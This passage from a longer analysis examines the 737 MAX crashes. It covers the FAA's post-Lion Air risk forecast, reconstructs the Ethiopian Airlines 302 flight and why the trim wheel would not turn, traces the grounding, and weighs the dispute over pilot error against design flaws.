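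The FAA could also argue, more convincingly, that neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive. Later crews had a warning and instructions that the Lion Air pilots lacked, so on this view the two flights are weak evidence of how crews would respond in December.

The directive probably helped, but the FAA's assumption required it to help a great deal. If half of all crews would have failed without it, cutting that to 1 in 100 meant preventing 49 of every 50 failures. Even starting from the more moderate 9.2 percent, it had to prevent about eight in nine. That was a lot to expect from a change to the flight manual that did not name MCAS and required no simulator practice. The assumption also had to hold worldwide, because only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service in March 2019 belonged to US airlines and most of the crews trained under other countries' regulators.

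The FAA later conceded part of this in written answers to Congress after the December 2019 hearing, saying that assumptions about crew response times during certification had "failed to take into account the full range of pilot experience" worldwide. It was referring to the MAX's original approval, but the 1 in 100 figure had the same weakness.

John Cox, a pilot and accident investigator, told the hearing that the "ensuing pandemonium" of simultaneous warnings was one reason the crews did not complete the runaway procedure immediately. He said he had great confidence in the FAA and Boeing and thought it inaccurate to blame one or two organizations for the crashes. But he also thought that before the second crash, investigators already had "compelling evidence" of the danger from a single failure, even though their work was unfinished.

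The MAX's record up to the grounding provides another check on the FAA's forecast. *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a ProgramBusiness repost of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives an unofficial industry estimate of roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights. Assuming five flights a day per aircraft, the FAA's forecast amounts to about one crash in 17 million flights, so the observed rate was more than 30 times higher. Two crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely, and bad luck could explain some of the gap. But even if the true rate were only an eighth of the observed one, it would be about four times the forecast.

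### Two reviews of whether Boeing had followed the rules

While the FAA was considering the risk, it and Boeing were also reviewing the MAX's approval. These reviews could have cast doubt on the 1 in 100 figure, because they examined the same assumptions about pilots. Instead, both ended up assessing whether Boeing had complied with FAA regulations.

Boeing presented its review, titled "MCAS Development and Certification Overview", to the FAA on 17 December 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing had left a single faulty AOA sensor out of its failure analysis and had not used a simulator to test the loss of one sensor followed by bad data from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable. Boeing found no "process violation or non-compliance" in either omission or in the removal of MCAS from the manual.

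Its treatment of repeated activations is the hardest to defend. Boeing found nothing wrong with its earlier judgment that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, although its safety board had declared them a safety issue on 15 November. According to slides reprinted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record, the board heard that if pilots did not fully undo each MCAS command, repeated cycles "can exceed column authority", leaving the pilots unable to hold the nose up.

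The slides also listed electrical failures as another possible source of false AOA readings, so Boeing had reason to doubt that the danger was limited to one badly calibrated sensor. A month later, Boeing could still accurately say that its engineers had once considered repeated activations harmless and that no rule had required them to check again. This answered the question about compliance, but it didn't help determine whether the aircraft was safe to fly in December.

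For the FAA's draft review of February 2019, staff at its Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office compared the documents Boeing had submitted on MCAS with what the certification plans called for. They couldn't always trace the evidence from the plans to the finished paperwork, and Boeing had to fill some of the gaps with emails and internal memos. The reviewers also noted assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, and described these as opportunities for improvement that did "not require corrective action".

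The FAA declined to give the House committee a copy because the document was only a draft, but it let committee staff read it remotely in May 2020. The file's metadata showed that an FAA employee had opened and printed it on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. The draft was still under management review at the time.

These reviews had some value, because a regulator needs to know whether a manufacturer broke the rules, and missing paperwork can reveal missing analysis. But a finding of compliance can be mistaken for evidence of safety. The rules had allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly, so checking Boeing's work against the rules could not show whether pilots actually would. The FAA's risk analysis relied on much the same assumption. Three pieces of work by Boeing and the FAA therefore seemed to support continued flight, but none independently tested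 the assumption about pilots, which was the weakest part of the case.

That winter, Boeing proposed Level A training for the revised MCAS, writing that the MCAS-related differences between the NG and the MAX did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or flight safety. The FAA's training board replied that Level A was appropriate only if safety would not suffer when pilots skipped or forgot the material. The letters concerned the revised software, but the same problem applied to the old software still in service, because the FAA's risk estimate depended on almost every crew remembering what the directive had told them.

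### How the FAA defended the decision

After the hearing, the FAA defended itself in written answers to Representative André Carson, printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record. It described TARAM as a scientific tool for quantifying risk, meant to help the review board decide how to reduce or eliminate a risk, and said it was not the agency's "sole decision-making tool". The FAA said it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately, and that it had acted by issuing the directive and starting work on a permanent design change before the December analysis. FlightGlobal also places the directive before the analysis.

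The defense is correct about the sequence of events, and it answers the charge that the FAA saw a forecast of 15 crashes and did nothing. But it does not explain why the interim measure was good enough. To justify that measure, the FAA needed some reason to believe that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly, and it gave none in its answers to Carson.

The answers do show that the FAA reconsidered the matter several times. Its staff presented the analysis to the review board on 28 November, 12 December (11 December in the House committee's report) and 6 February. A Boeing safety engineer attended all three meetings as an observer, so Boeing could have learned of the forecast. On 13 February, less than four weeks before the second crash, the manager of the FAA's Seattle office met the MAX's chief project engineer to discuss and sign a schedule for the fix based on the analysis.

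At the hearing, DeFazio asked Dickson, who had taken over the FAA after both crashes, whether the analysis should have led the agency to ground the MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Dickson replied that the FAA was a "data-driven organization", that no number of accidents was acceptable, and that it had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. The FAA had, however, known enough to model the exact failure. Investigators still had to work out why the sensor was wrong and what the crew had understood, but the FAA did not need those answers to see that another bad sensor could cause the same dives.

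Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, gave the most direct defense of keeping the aircraft flying. When the committee's staff said to him in December 2019 that the FAA had decided the changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." When they added that the aircraft was meanwhile flying with pilots as the protection against a catastrophic failure, he replied that "we rely on the pilots to do certain things."

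Every airliner relies on pilots to handle some failures, such as engine fires and failed instruments, and no regulator could certify an aircraft if it assumed that they would do nothing. But relying on pilots is only reasonable for tasks they can be expected to perform under the conditions they will actually face. Bahrami's general principle was sensible, but the FAA still had to show that it applied to MCAS.

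He knew how TARAM worked in general and believed his staff had used it correctly, but he told the committee's staff that he was "not familiar with the details" of the MAX forecast. The FAA would not tell DeFazio who in its leadership had known about the analysis. It also refused his request for internal messages on the subject, noting that the committee's staff had already interviewed the people who prepared the analysis. It therefore remains unclear whether anyone with the authority to ground the fleet had seen the 1 in 100 figure and considered whether it was plausible.

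Bahrami said he relied on his team for technical work, which is normal for someone in his position, and that he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes. Emails show that Elizabeth Pasztor, a Boeing vice president responsible for safety, asked him on 24 January 2019 to talk for a few minutes about Lion Air. They arranged a call for the next morning, but the committee could not establish whether it took place.

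The committee's staff emphasize Bahrami's career. He had worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, and spent four years at an industry association that represents Boeing before returning to the FAA in 2017. This history is a reason to examine his judgment closely, but it does not show that his judgment was wrong. The staff acknowledge that he played no part in certifying the MAX, because he returned four months after the FAA approved it.

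In June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, published a timeline of the MAX's certification and the response to the first crash. The House committee relies on it for the July 2019 target date and for the FAA's explanation that the Ethiopian crash had overtaken its February draft. The Senate Commerce Committee, then led by Republicans, later reported that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. This is an allegation, but Democrats ran the House inquiry, so partisanship is a less likely explanation for both committees' distrust of the FAA.

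The Senate committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests while it was deciding whether to let the grounded MAX fly again. It was trying to measure what it had assumed in December 2018.

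## The second crash as a test of the pilot procedure

The November directive was based on the prediction that crews who had read about repeated nose-down trim would recognize it and stop it with the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 set those switches to CUTOUT 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the aircraft crashed about three minutes later. The switches stopped MCAS, as Boeing and the FAA had said they would, but the stabilizer stayed badly out of trim and the pilots could not move it back by hand.

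### The flight

The reconstruction below uses the flight data and cockpit recordings in the final report by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. Times are local to Addis Ababa, three hours ahead of Universal Time.

The takeoff was normal until 8:38:44, when the aircraft was about 50 feet up. The left AOA reading then jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and continued almost to the end of the flight, and his airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. A caution light for the anti-ice system came on a few seconds later.

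The captain, who was flying, called for the autopilot twice, and it disconnected each time. On the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet, it stayed on for 32 seconds. MCAS was inactive while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was using the same false data. The left-side computer had calculated a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate and trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units. When the autopilot disconnected at 8:39:56, the aircraft was descending at about 1,400 feet a minute. The first officer had started retracting the flaps on the captain's order, and MCAS activated when they were fully up.

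| MCAS command began | Effect on the trim (units) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 4.6 to 2.1 in 9 seconds | Trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | 2.3 to 0.4 in about 7 seconds | Trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | None | Had already set the switches to CUTOUT |
| 8:43:21 | 2.3 to 1.0 in 5 seconds | Pulled on the column, with no further electric trim |

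The captain's longer correction moved the stabilizer 1.9 units in nine seconds, or about 0.21 units a second, while MCAS moved it at 0.27 units a second. At that rate, he would have needed about 20 seconds on the switch to bring the stabilizer from 0.4 back to 4.6 units. He stopped after nine seconds, just after the ground-proximity warnings had ended.

At 8:40:35 the first officer, who had 361 total flying hours, twice suggested the stabilizer trim cutout. The captain agreed. The flight recorder does not record the position of the switches, but the next MCAS command did not move the stabilizer, as it would have if the power had been on.

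The aircraft was then 1,500 feet above the airport and flying at 332 knots. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and dropped when only one did. By 8:43:11 the aircraft had still climbed to 6,200 feet above the airport.

They also kept accelerating, because the engines stayed near their takeoff setting of 94 percent N1, a measure of how fast the fan turns. The autothrottle did not move on to the next stage of the climb as it normally would, because the airspeed readings on the two sides of the aircraft now differed and the flight management computer had stopped sending it valid commands. The crew got no alert about this. At 8:41:20 the overspeed warning, a clacker, began as the aircraft passed 340 knots, its maximum operating speed. Both pilots said "speed", but the thrust stayed high.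 The captain now had the stick shaker warning that he was too slow and the clacker warning that he was too fast, and on his display the false minimum speed had risen above the real maximum.

At 8:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try it manually. The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the trim wheel's handle folding out, and about five seconds later the first officer said that wasn't working either. The captain immediately asked him to pull on the column again.

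At 8:43:04 the captain said that their pull was not enough. A few seconds later he said, "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The crew tried the autopilot once more without success, then made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim, which was still at 2.3 units afterward. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated for the last time. While it ran, the crew's pull dropped from 100 to 78 pounds, and the nose fell to almost 8 degrees below the horizon. They then pulled harder, without effect. The bureau gives the peak force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account. The recordings stopped 23 seconds after the last MCAS command began, with the nose more than 40 degrees down and the airspeed at 500 knots.

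FlightGlobal's *Trim cut-out puzzle emerges from Ethiopian crash* identified the crew's return to electric trim as the likely focus of the inquiry. The crew's reason is not on the recording, but the most plausible one is that their arms were failing, the manual trim wheel had not moved, and the electric motor was the only other way to move the stabilizer. Electric trim might have worked, because MCAS could not act while a pilot was holding the trim switch, and about 12 seconds of trimming at 0.21 units a second would have removed most of the mistrim. The crew's two inputs were too short to show whether the motor could have kept up that rate against the air load at 367 knots.

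### Why the trim wheel would not turn

The stabilizer pivots near its rear, and a long screw at the front moves its leading edge up or down. The trim wheels in the cockpit turn that screw through cables. Lowering the leading edge raises the aircraft's nose.

The harder the pilots pull on the column to keep the nose up, the harder the trim wheel is to turn. Pulling raises the elevators, which sit behind the stabilizer's pivot, and the air pushes them down. That push tends to lift the stabilizer's leading edge, so the screw has to turn against it. If the pilots relax their pull, the wheel gets easier to turn but the nose drops.

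A simple approximation shows how the load grows. The pilots need more elevator as the mistrim increases, and the force of the air rises with the square of the speed, so:

load on the screw ∝ speed² × mistrim

When the first officer tried the trim wheel, the stabilizer was 2.5 units out of trim and the aircraft was flying at 340 knots, according to FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry. In simulator tests at that trim setting, pilots could not turn the wheel at any speed above 220 knots. The Ethiopian crew would have needed about 40 turns. Even at one turn a second, which is optimistic for a stiff wheel, one pilot would have had to let go of the control column for 40 seconds.

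The speed term alone makes the load at 340 knots about 2.4 times the load at 220. The real difference was probably smaller, because an aircraft needs more nose-up trim when it flies slowly, so the same stabilizer setting is further from the correct one at 220 knots. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* (Magnis, 2020), a forum post that paraphrases the test results, gives 6.8 units as the setting for hands-off flight at 220 knots. The mistrim would then be 4.5 units instead of 2.5, and the load at 340 knots would be only about a third higher than at 220. Slowing down was therefore necessary but would not have made the wheel easy to turn, and the crew had more than 100 knots to lose first. Reducing thrust on engines that hang below the wing also tends to lower the nose, the opposite of what the crew needed.

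Levin reported in *Ethiopia Says Boeing Pilot Training for Max Jet Was Inadequate* that pilots in a MAX simulator in Ethiopia could not turn the trim wheels, and that separate tests in a special Boeing simulator led to similar conclusions.

Pilots have a technique, sometimes called the roller coaster, for turning the trim wheel when the load on the stabilizer makes it too hard to move. They let the nose drop to reduce the load, turn the wheel quickly, pull up and repeat. The aircraft loses a lot of height in the process. The forum thread *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots* relays the results of a test by the trade magazine Aviation Week, in which a crew started at 10,000 feet and 250 knots with the stabilizer at 2 units. They could not move the wheel at first, and they lost 8,000 feet getting the aircraft back into trim. The Ethiopian jet was only about 3,000 feet above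 the airport when the first officer tried the wheel.

People outside the MAX program were able to identify the problem. Peter Lemme, who had left Boeing 22 years earlier, described the difficulty of cranking the trim wheel while holding the nose up before the preliminary report came out, and without mentioning the Ethiopian flight. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* reports that the YouTube channel Mentour Pilot and the news site Leeham News recreated the same conditions in a simulator. If outsiders could work this out within weeks, Boeing and the FAA could have checked in November whether hand trimming was practical after a full MCAS command.

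The manual trim wheel had worked on the Lion Air flight of 28 October, whose crew trimmed by hand for more than an hour, presumably with less speed or less mistrim at the start. That success may have made the procedure look more reliable than it was. The FAA's risk model divided crews into those who stopped MCAS and those who did not, so it also failed to account for a crew that stopped MCAS but then could not trim by hand, as happened on the Ethiopian flight.

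### What the crew knew, and which steps they followed

Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* confirms that Ethiopian Airlines revised its MAX flight manuals on the day the FAA issued its directive, although the investigators did not establish whether crews received more information about MCAS. The aircraft's records date the revision to 8 November, a week before Boeing delivered the jet.

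Neither pilot is known to have practiced an MCAS failure, and the directive did not require it. The captain, 29, had 8,122 flying hours, but only 103 on the MAX. According to SKYbrary, he learned the differences from the older 737 through computer-based training in July 2018. His last simulator check was on 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash, so he had not been in a simulator since the directive. The bureau's tables differ on whether that check covered the MAX or the older model. The first officer, 25, passed his last simulator check on 3 December, after the directive, and qualified on the 737 and the MAX nine days later, but he had almost no airline experience.

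Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, presented the preliminary report on 4 April 2019 and told reporters that the crew had repeatedly performed all the manufacturer's procedures, as DW's *First Ethiopia crash report* (2019) recorded. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* pointed out that the crew had turned electric trim back on, which conflicted with her claim. The table compares their actions with Boeing's instructions for a runaway stabilizer, including the notes it added in November, and with the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed.

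| Instruction | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Hold the column firmly. | Followed, eventually with both pilots pulling |
| Fly without the autopilot. | Not followed. They engaged it once, and tried again near the end |
| Electric trim can be used to relieve the column before cutting power. | Partly followed. They stopped with the trim still at 2.3 units |
| Set both switches to CUTOUT. | Followed |
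| Trim with the hand wheel. | Tried briefly, without success |
| Leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. | Not followed |
| For unreliable airspeed, disconnect the autothrottle and set a moderate thrust. | Not followed |

The minister's claim was therefore too strong. But the crew followed the step that Boeing and the FAA had emphasized most, despite a stick shaker, false instrument readings and several warnings. The third row mattered most. Once the electric trim was off, the pilots were left with whatever mistrim remained, so they needed to restore the trim first. In its note, Boeing told crews they could do this but did not warn them that the trim wheel might be impossible to turn if they didn't. A pilot who had just seen the trim run away twice had good reason to cut the power as soon as possible.

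The missed thrust setting is harder to excuse, because high speed made everything else worse. The crew had both airspeed readings in front of them, and both were rising. But the instruction to set thrust was on a different checklist from the one they were using, and reducing power close to the ground with an active stall warning goes against a pilot's instincts. The NTSB later criticized the Ethiopian bureau for saying too little about the crew's performance, as did France's BEA in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

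After the preliminary report, Boeing no longer disputed that MCAS had started the dives. Muilenburg acknowledged that the system had activated on both accident flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

### What damaged the sensor

The investigators never agreed on why the left sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The Ethiopian bureau suspected an electrical fault that had been in the aircraft since Boeing built it.

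The bureau's investigators twice searched a 3,000-foot stretch of ground beside the runway and found no bird remains and no piece of the vane. Airport staff who scared off birds and collected dead ones had not found any remains either. The bureau also listed faults from the aircraft's short life that it said a bird could not explain. Eighteen days after delivery, pilots reported fluctuating altitude and vertical speed and a tendency to roll under autopilot. Shortly before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground, failed to start. The bureau also complained that Collins Aerospace, the sensor's maker, had not considered damaged wiring or unstable power in its analysis.

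The recorded data favor the NTSB's explanation. The left AOA reading jumped by tens of degrees in less than a second, and the anti-ice caution appeared about four seconds later. When the crew checked that caution near the end of the flight, it concerned the left vane, which is heated to prevent icing. Losing the vane would explain both the false angle and the heater fault. The earlier instrument faults had not come back after repairs, and a power unit that won't start is weak evidence of a fault in an AOA sensor. But an electrical fault could in principle affect both the sensor and its heater, and without the vane nobody can rule that out completely.

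Whether a bird or a production fault disabled the Ethiopian jet's sensor, the failure counted against the view that Lion Air had been a "one-off". The Lion Air sensor was a miscalibrated used part. The Ethiopian jet was less than four months old, and its sensor gave normal readings during the takeoff roll and then failed suddenly. If a bird was the cause, the same thing could happen to any MAX at any airport, however well it was maintained. If the cause was a production fault, other new jets could have it too.

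### The grounding

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its own MAX jets on the day of the crash. China's regulator was the first major authority to act. On 11 March it ordered Chinese airlines to suspend MAX flights, noting that two recently delivered aircraft of the same type had crashed during takeoff. Indonesia also suspended flights that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The EU's safety agency said it could not rule out similar causes for the two crashes.

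The FAA and Boeing resisted a grounding for longer. On 11 March the FAA told other countries' regulators that the MAX was airworthy and that it had no data from which to draw conclusions about the accident. It also said it would require changes to MCAS no later than April. Boeing now discussed its software update publicly, saying it would make "an already safe aircraft even safer". The next day Boeing said it had full confidence in the MAX and no basis for issuing new guidance to airlines. Muilenburg gave President Trump the same assurance by telephone. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding.

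Satellite data changed the FAA's position. Airliners regularly broadcast their location, altitude and vertical speed, and satellites can pick up these signals where ground receivers are sparse. On the morning of 13 March, Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, closed Canadian airspace to the MAX. His experts had compared the Ethiopian flight's vertical profile with that of Lion Air 610 and found similar fluctuations. He did not consider this conclusive, but he thought the resemblance was strong enough to act on. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon, citing the refined satellite data and wreckage that indicated how the Ethiopian aircraft had been configured just after takeoff.

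The two profiles looked alike for partly different reasons. For most of the Lion Air flight, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up. On the Ethiopian flight, the switches disabled MCAS for about half the flight, during which the aircraft rose and fell as the pilots' combined pull strengthened and weakened. The comparison pointed to the right cause, but altitude and speed alone could not confirm it, and investigators in France had not yet read the recorders.

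China and the European Union grounded the aircraft because they could not rule out a shared cause, while the FAA waited for evidence of one. The FAA's approach was harder to defend because it had already decided before the second crash that MCAS needed a redesign, and it was allowing the fleet to fly on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

A second crash was very unlikely if that assumption was correct. The fleet flew about 105 aircraft-years between the directive and the Ethiopian crash, enough to expect roughly one false MCAS activation at the rate implied by the FAA's forecast. The chance of a crash in that time was about 1 percent if 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, 11 percent if 1 in 10 failed and 43 percent if half failed. The FAA could have made this calculation without the flight recorders, but it needed some reason to think that MCAS was involved, and for three days after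 the crash the evidence for that was circumstantial.

Many of the explanations that had fitted the first crash also did not fit the second. The two airlines trained their pilots in different countries and under different regulators. Ethiopian's mechanics had not recently replaced the AOA sensor, as Lion Air's had. The Lion Air first officer who missed his trim inputs had thousands of flight hours, while the Ethiopian first officer who suggested the cutout switches had a few hundred. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, but the Ethiopian pilots flew with manuals that described its behavior. Both crashes still involved the same aircraft model, a false reading from one AOA sensor and software that kept trimming nose-down in response.

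Both crews could have made mistakes even though the crashes shared a cause in the design. But the FAA's estimate had to cover pilots at airlines outside the United States, who are a large part of the world's pilots. That would be true even if, as someone could still argue, those airlines trained their pilots poorly and better crews would have saved both aircraft.

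## The dispute over the pilots' share of the cause

Better flying might have saved both aircraft, as it had saved the Lion Air jet the night before its crash. Among those who accept this, some think airlines are putting weak pilots in the cockpit and that new software won't fix that. Others think the pilots' mistakes matter much less than the fact that Boeing built an airliner its pilots had to rescue.

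### The case for a large pilot share

The flight of 28 October is the best evidence against the crew of Lion Air 610, because that flight's crew landed the same aircraft with the same false reading, software and gaps in the manual.

The skill the pilots needed was also fairly basic. KNKT gives three ways to survive repeated MCAS commands: leave the electric trim alone so that MCAS does not reset, hold the trim switch until the column no longer feels heavy, or use the cutout switches. The second is a routine part of flying and requires no knowledge of MCAS. The captain of Lion Air 610 did it for more than five minutes, but the first officer did not, although the instruments on his side were correct. KNKT attributes the difference to training or experience.

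KNKT thought the crew's workload before the flaps came up "was high but should have been manageable". The first officer was slow to find a checklist that the handbook lists on its cover, and his training records showed the same trouble identifying checklists. Lion Air addressed such weaknesses with extra briefings or rehearsals, which KNKT judged ineffective. The captain did not divide the work or check whether the first officer had carried out the memorized steps he asked for.

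The argument that the pilots share responsibility for the Ethiopian crash rests on what the official report left out. The Ethiopian bureau's contributing factors concern MCAS, the certification of the MAX and Boeing's training material, and Flightradar24 noted that the bureau did not address the crew's actions. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the bureau failed to include them. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB accepted MCAS as a factor but held that poor management by the crew and poor preparation by the airline also contributed significantly. It sent the bureau further comments (NTSB, 2023) a month later.

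France's BEA (2023) agreed with the bureau about MCAS. Its objection mainly concerned the 76 seconds between the failure of the vane and the first MCAS command. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* quotes the BEA's finding that there was "no discussion nor diagnosis" of what was happening. The crew also left the thrust high, which made the aircraft much harder to control later. These criticisms are hard to dismiss as a defense of Boeing, because the NTSB had objected to Boeing's press release in 2018 and Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is based in France.

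Langewiesche (2019) argued more broadly in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, published in the New York Times Magazine, that fast-growing airlines, especially in developing countries, were hiring pilots who flew by script and depended on autopilots. He said these pilots lacked airmanship, the judgment and feel for an aircraft that let a pilot cope when no checklist quite fits. A post in the forum thread *Boeing Board to Call for Safety Changes After 737 Max Crashes* (2019) quotes him describing a first officer who had "some rote knowledge of cockpit procedures" but, like his captain, was weak in airmanship. Representative Sam Graves of Missouri, a pilot and the senior Republican on the House committee, also based his argument on airmanship.

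This argument is most persuasive as a warning about future failures. If airlines are short of pilots who can fly by hand under stress, the same crews will still face other dangers after MCAS is repaired. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety jobs at Delta and Airbus, raised a similar concern about the Ethiopian report. He complained in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the bureau had not properly explored "why the flight crew failed to take meaningful action".

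### The case for the design

To rate the danger of a false MCAS activation, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false AOA reading behind the activation, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments. This is the central finding of the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019.

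The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly, but partly on the condition that the manufacturers design their systems and warnings to minimize crew errors. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and the industry warned that existing methods of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

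The pilots on both Lion Air flights responded quickly, pulling on the column within two or three seconds of the first MCAS activation, according to KNKT. But they were reacting to the force they felt in their hands. Boeing had assumed that pilots would then trim that force away, and these pilots did not do so consistently.

The pilots also had little reason to think of the right checklist, the one for a runaway stabilizer. KNKT agreed with Endsley, the former Air Force scientist, that an MCAS failure did not look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer, partly because MCAS stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switch. KNKT added that the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the trim wheel, and that pilots moving to the MAX did not review the checklist in their training.

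Sullenberger, the captain of the Hudson River landing, is the usual example of good airmanship, but his testimony counts against the airmanship argument. He flew recreations of both accidents in a MAX simulator and told Congress in June 2019 that he could see how the crews had struggled, according to CNN's *Sullenberger's experience in a 737 MAX simulator* (2019). He said that being startled "absolutely interferes with one's ability to quickly analyze the crisis" and called MCAS "fatally flawed", according to WJCT's *Pilots Criticize Boeing, Saying 737 Max ‘Should Never Have Been Approved’*. This is one pilot's judgment, but he knew what was about to go wrong when he flew the simulations.

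Sullenberger (2019) also pointed out in *Statement of Chesley B. “Sully” Sullenberger III* that two such crashes of a new aircraft type within five months were "unprecedented in modern aviation history". Weak pilots fly every kind of airliner, so even if these pilots were weak, that alone can't explain why this type crashed twice so soon.

Other aviation writers answered Langewiesche. *Flying* magazine argued that nobody can predict how people will react to a cascade of emergencies, so Boeing and the FAA had a duty to design for pilots as they are. *Plane & Pilot*'s "Going Direct" objected that Boeing had concealed MCAS and that experienced pilots had struggled with it too.

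The NTSB avoided the question of how well the accident crews had flown and made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Require Boeing to revisit every MAX safety assessment in which it assumed immediate and correct action by pilots. Boeing should consider all the alerts that could occur together, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Require the same for every other airliner type that the United States has certified.
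- Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
- Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures.
- Write those methods into the certification rules.
- Develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which of many alerts to deal with first.
- Require airliners to have such systems.

### KNKT's nine contributing factors

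KNKT defines a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. It lists nine for Lion Air 610, in chronological order, and warns that the order does not show how much each one contributed:

1. During design and certification, Boeing made assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions. They followed industry guidelines but proved wrong.
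2. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable for MCAS, and the design met every certification requirement.
3. MCAS relied on one AOA sensor, which left it vulnerable to a false reading.
4. The manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS and too little on the use of trim.
5. The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work, so the crew could not report it and it could not help mechanics find the bad sensor.
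6. The replacement sensor came out of an earlier repair miscalibrated, and the repair shop did not notice.
7. KNKT could not establish that the mechanic had tested the sensor properly after installing it, and the error went unnoticed again.
8. The crew of 28 October did not log the stick shaker or their use of the runaway stabilizer checklist.
9. The crew of Lion Air 610 could not effectively manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. KNKT blames the difficulty of the situation along with weak handling, checklist work and communication, which instructors had already seen in training.

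Five of the nine contributing factors in KNKT's report concern the design or what Boeing told pilots, and only the last concerns the crew that crashed, but these counts don't measure anyone's share of the cause. KNKT could have merged the first three, since the assumption about how crews would respond made a single sensor acceptable, or split the ninth into several. Some summaries add a ranking that KNKT declined to give. For example, Molloy (2019) wrote in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators had found Boeing to be "the catalyst".

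The first and ninth factors describe, from opposite sides, much the same gap between what Boeing assumed the crew would do and what they did. The use of a single sensor also depended on that assumption. Boeing had rated a false activation "major", and KNKT explains that a failure with that rating may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "hazardous" one may occur only once in 10 million. KNKT put the actual rate for the MAX's sensors at about one failure in a million hours, a crude estimate from a single case. On those figures, one sensor was reliable enough if pilots could cope with a false activation, but failed ten times too often if they couldn't.

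KNKT's chief investigator went a little further than the definition when he told a press conference, "If one of the nine hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have happened" (Karmini and Mason, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). How likely that is depends on the factor. A version of MCAS that rejected the bad reading would almost certainly have prevented this crash. A working AOA DISAGREE alert might have led the mechanic in Jakarta to the sensor, or he might have run out of time.

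### Several causes can each be necessary

The crash required a false sensor reading, software that acted on it and a crew that did not recover, and removing any one of these would have prevented it. It can therefore be true both that a better crew would have survived and that the same crew would have survived in an aircraft with a better MCAS. The NTSB's criticism of Boeing's assumptions in 2019 is consistent with its criticism in 2022 of the Ethiopian accident report for omitting the crew's mistakes.

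No percentage can sensibly express the pilots' share of the cause. If three conditions are all necessary for an accident, removing any one prevents it entirely, so one could attribute 100 percent of the accident to each.

Which factor seems to have made the difference depends on what people compare. Comparing the Lion Air jet's last two flights points to the crew, because the aircraft and the fault were the same. Boeing invited this comparison in its statement of 27 November.

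Its own records also covered 737s whose stick shakers had gone off around takeoff, mostly because of AOA failures. Apart from the flight of 28 October, the records give the outcome of 25 such flights, and all of them landed. Nearly all of these aircraft were presumably older 737s without MCAS. Their crews faced much the same false warning as the Lion Air pilots, so MCAS stands out as a difference.

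Adding the three flights with known false MCAS activations to those 25 gives 28 flights, two of which crashed. If MCAS made no difference, any two of the 28 would have been equally likely to crash. Only three of the 378 possible pairs consist entirely of MCAS flights, so the chance that both crashes would be among them is under 1 percent.

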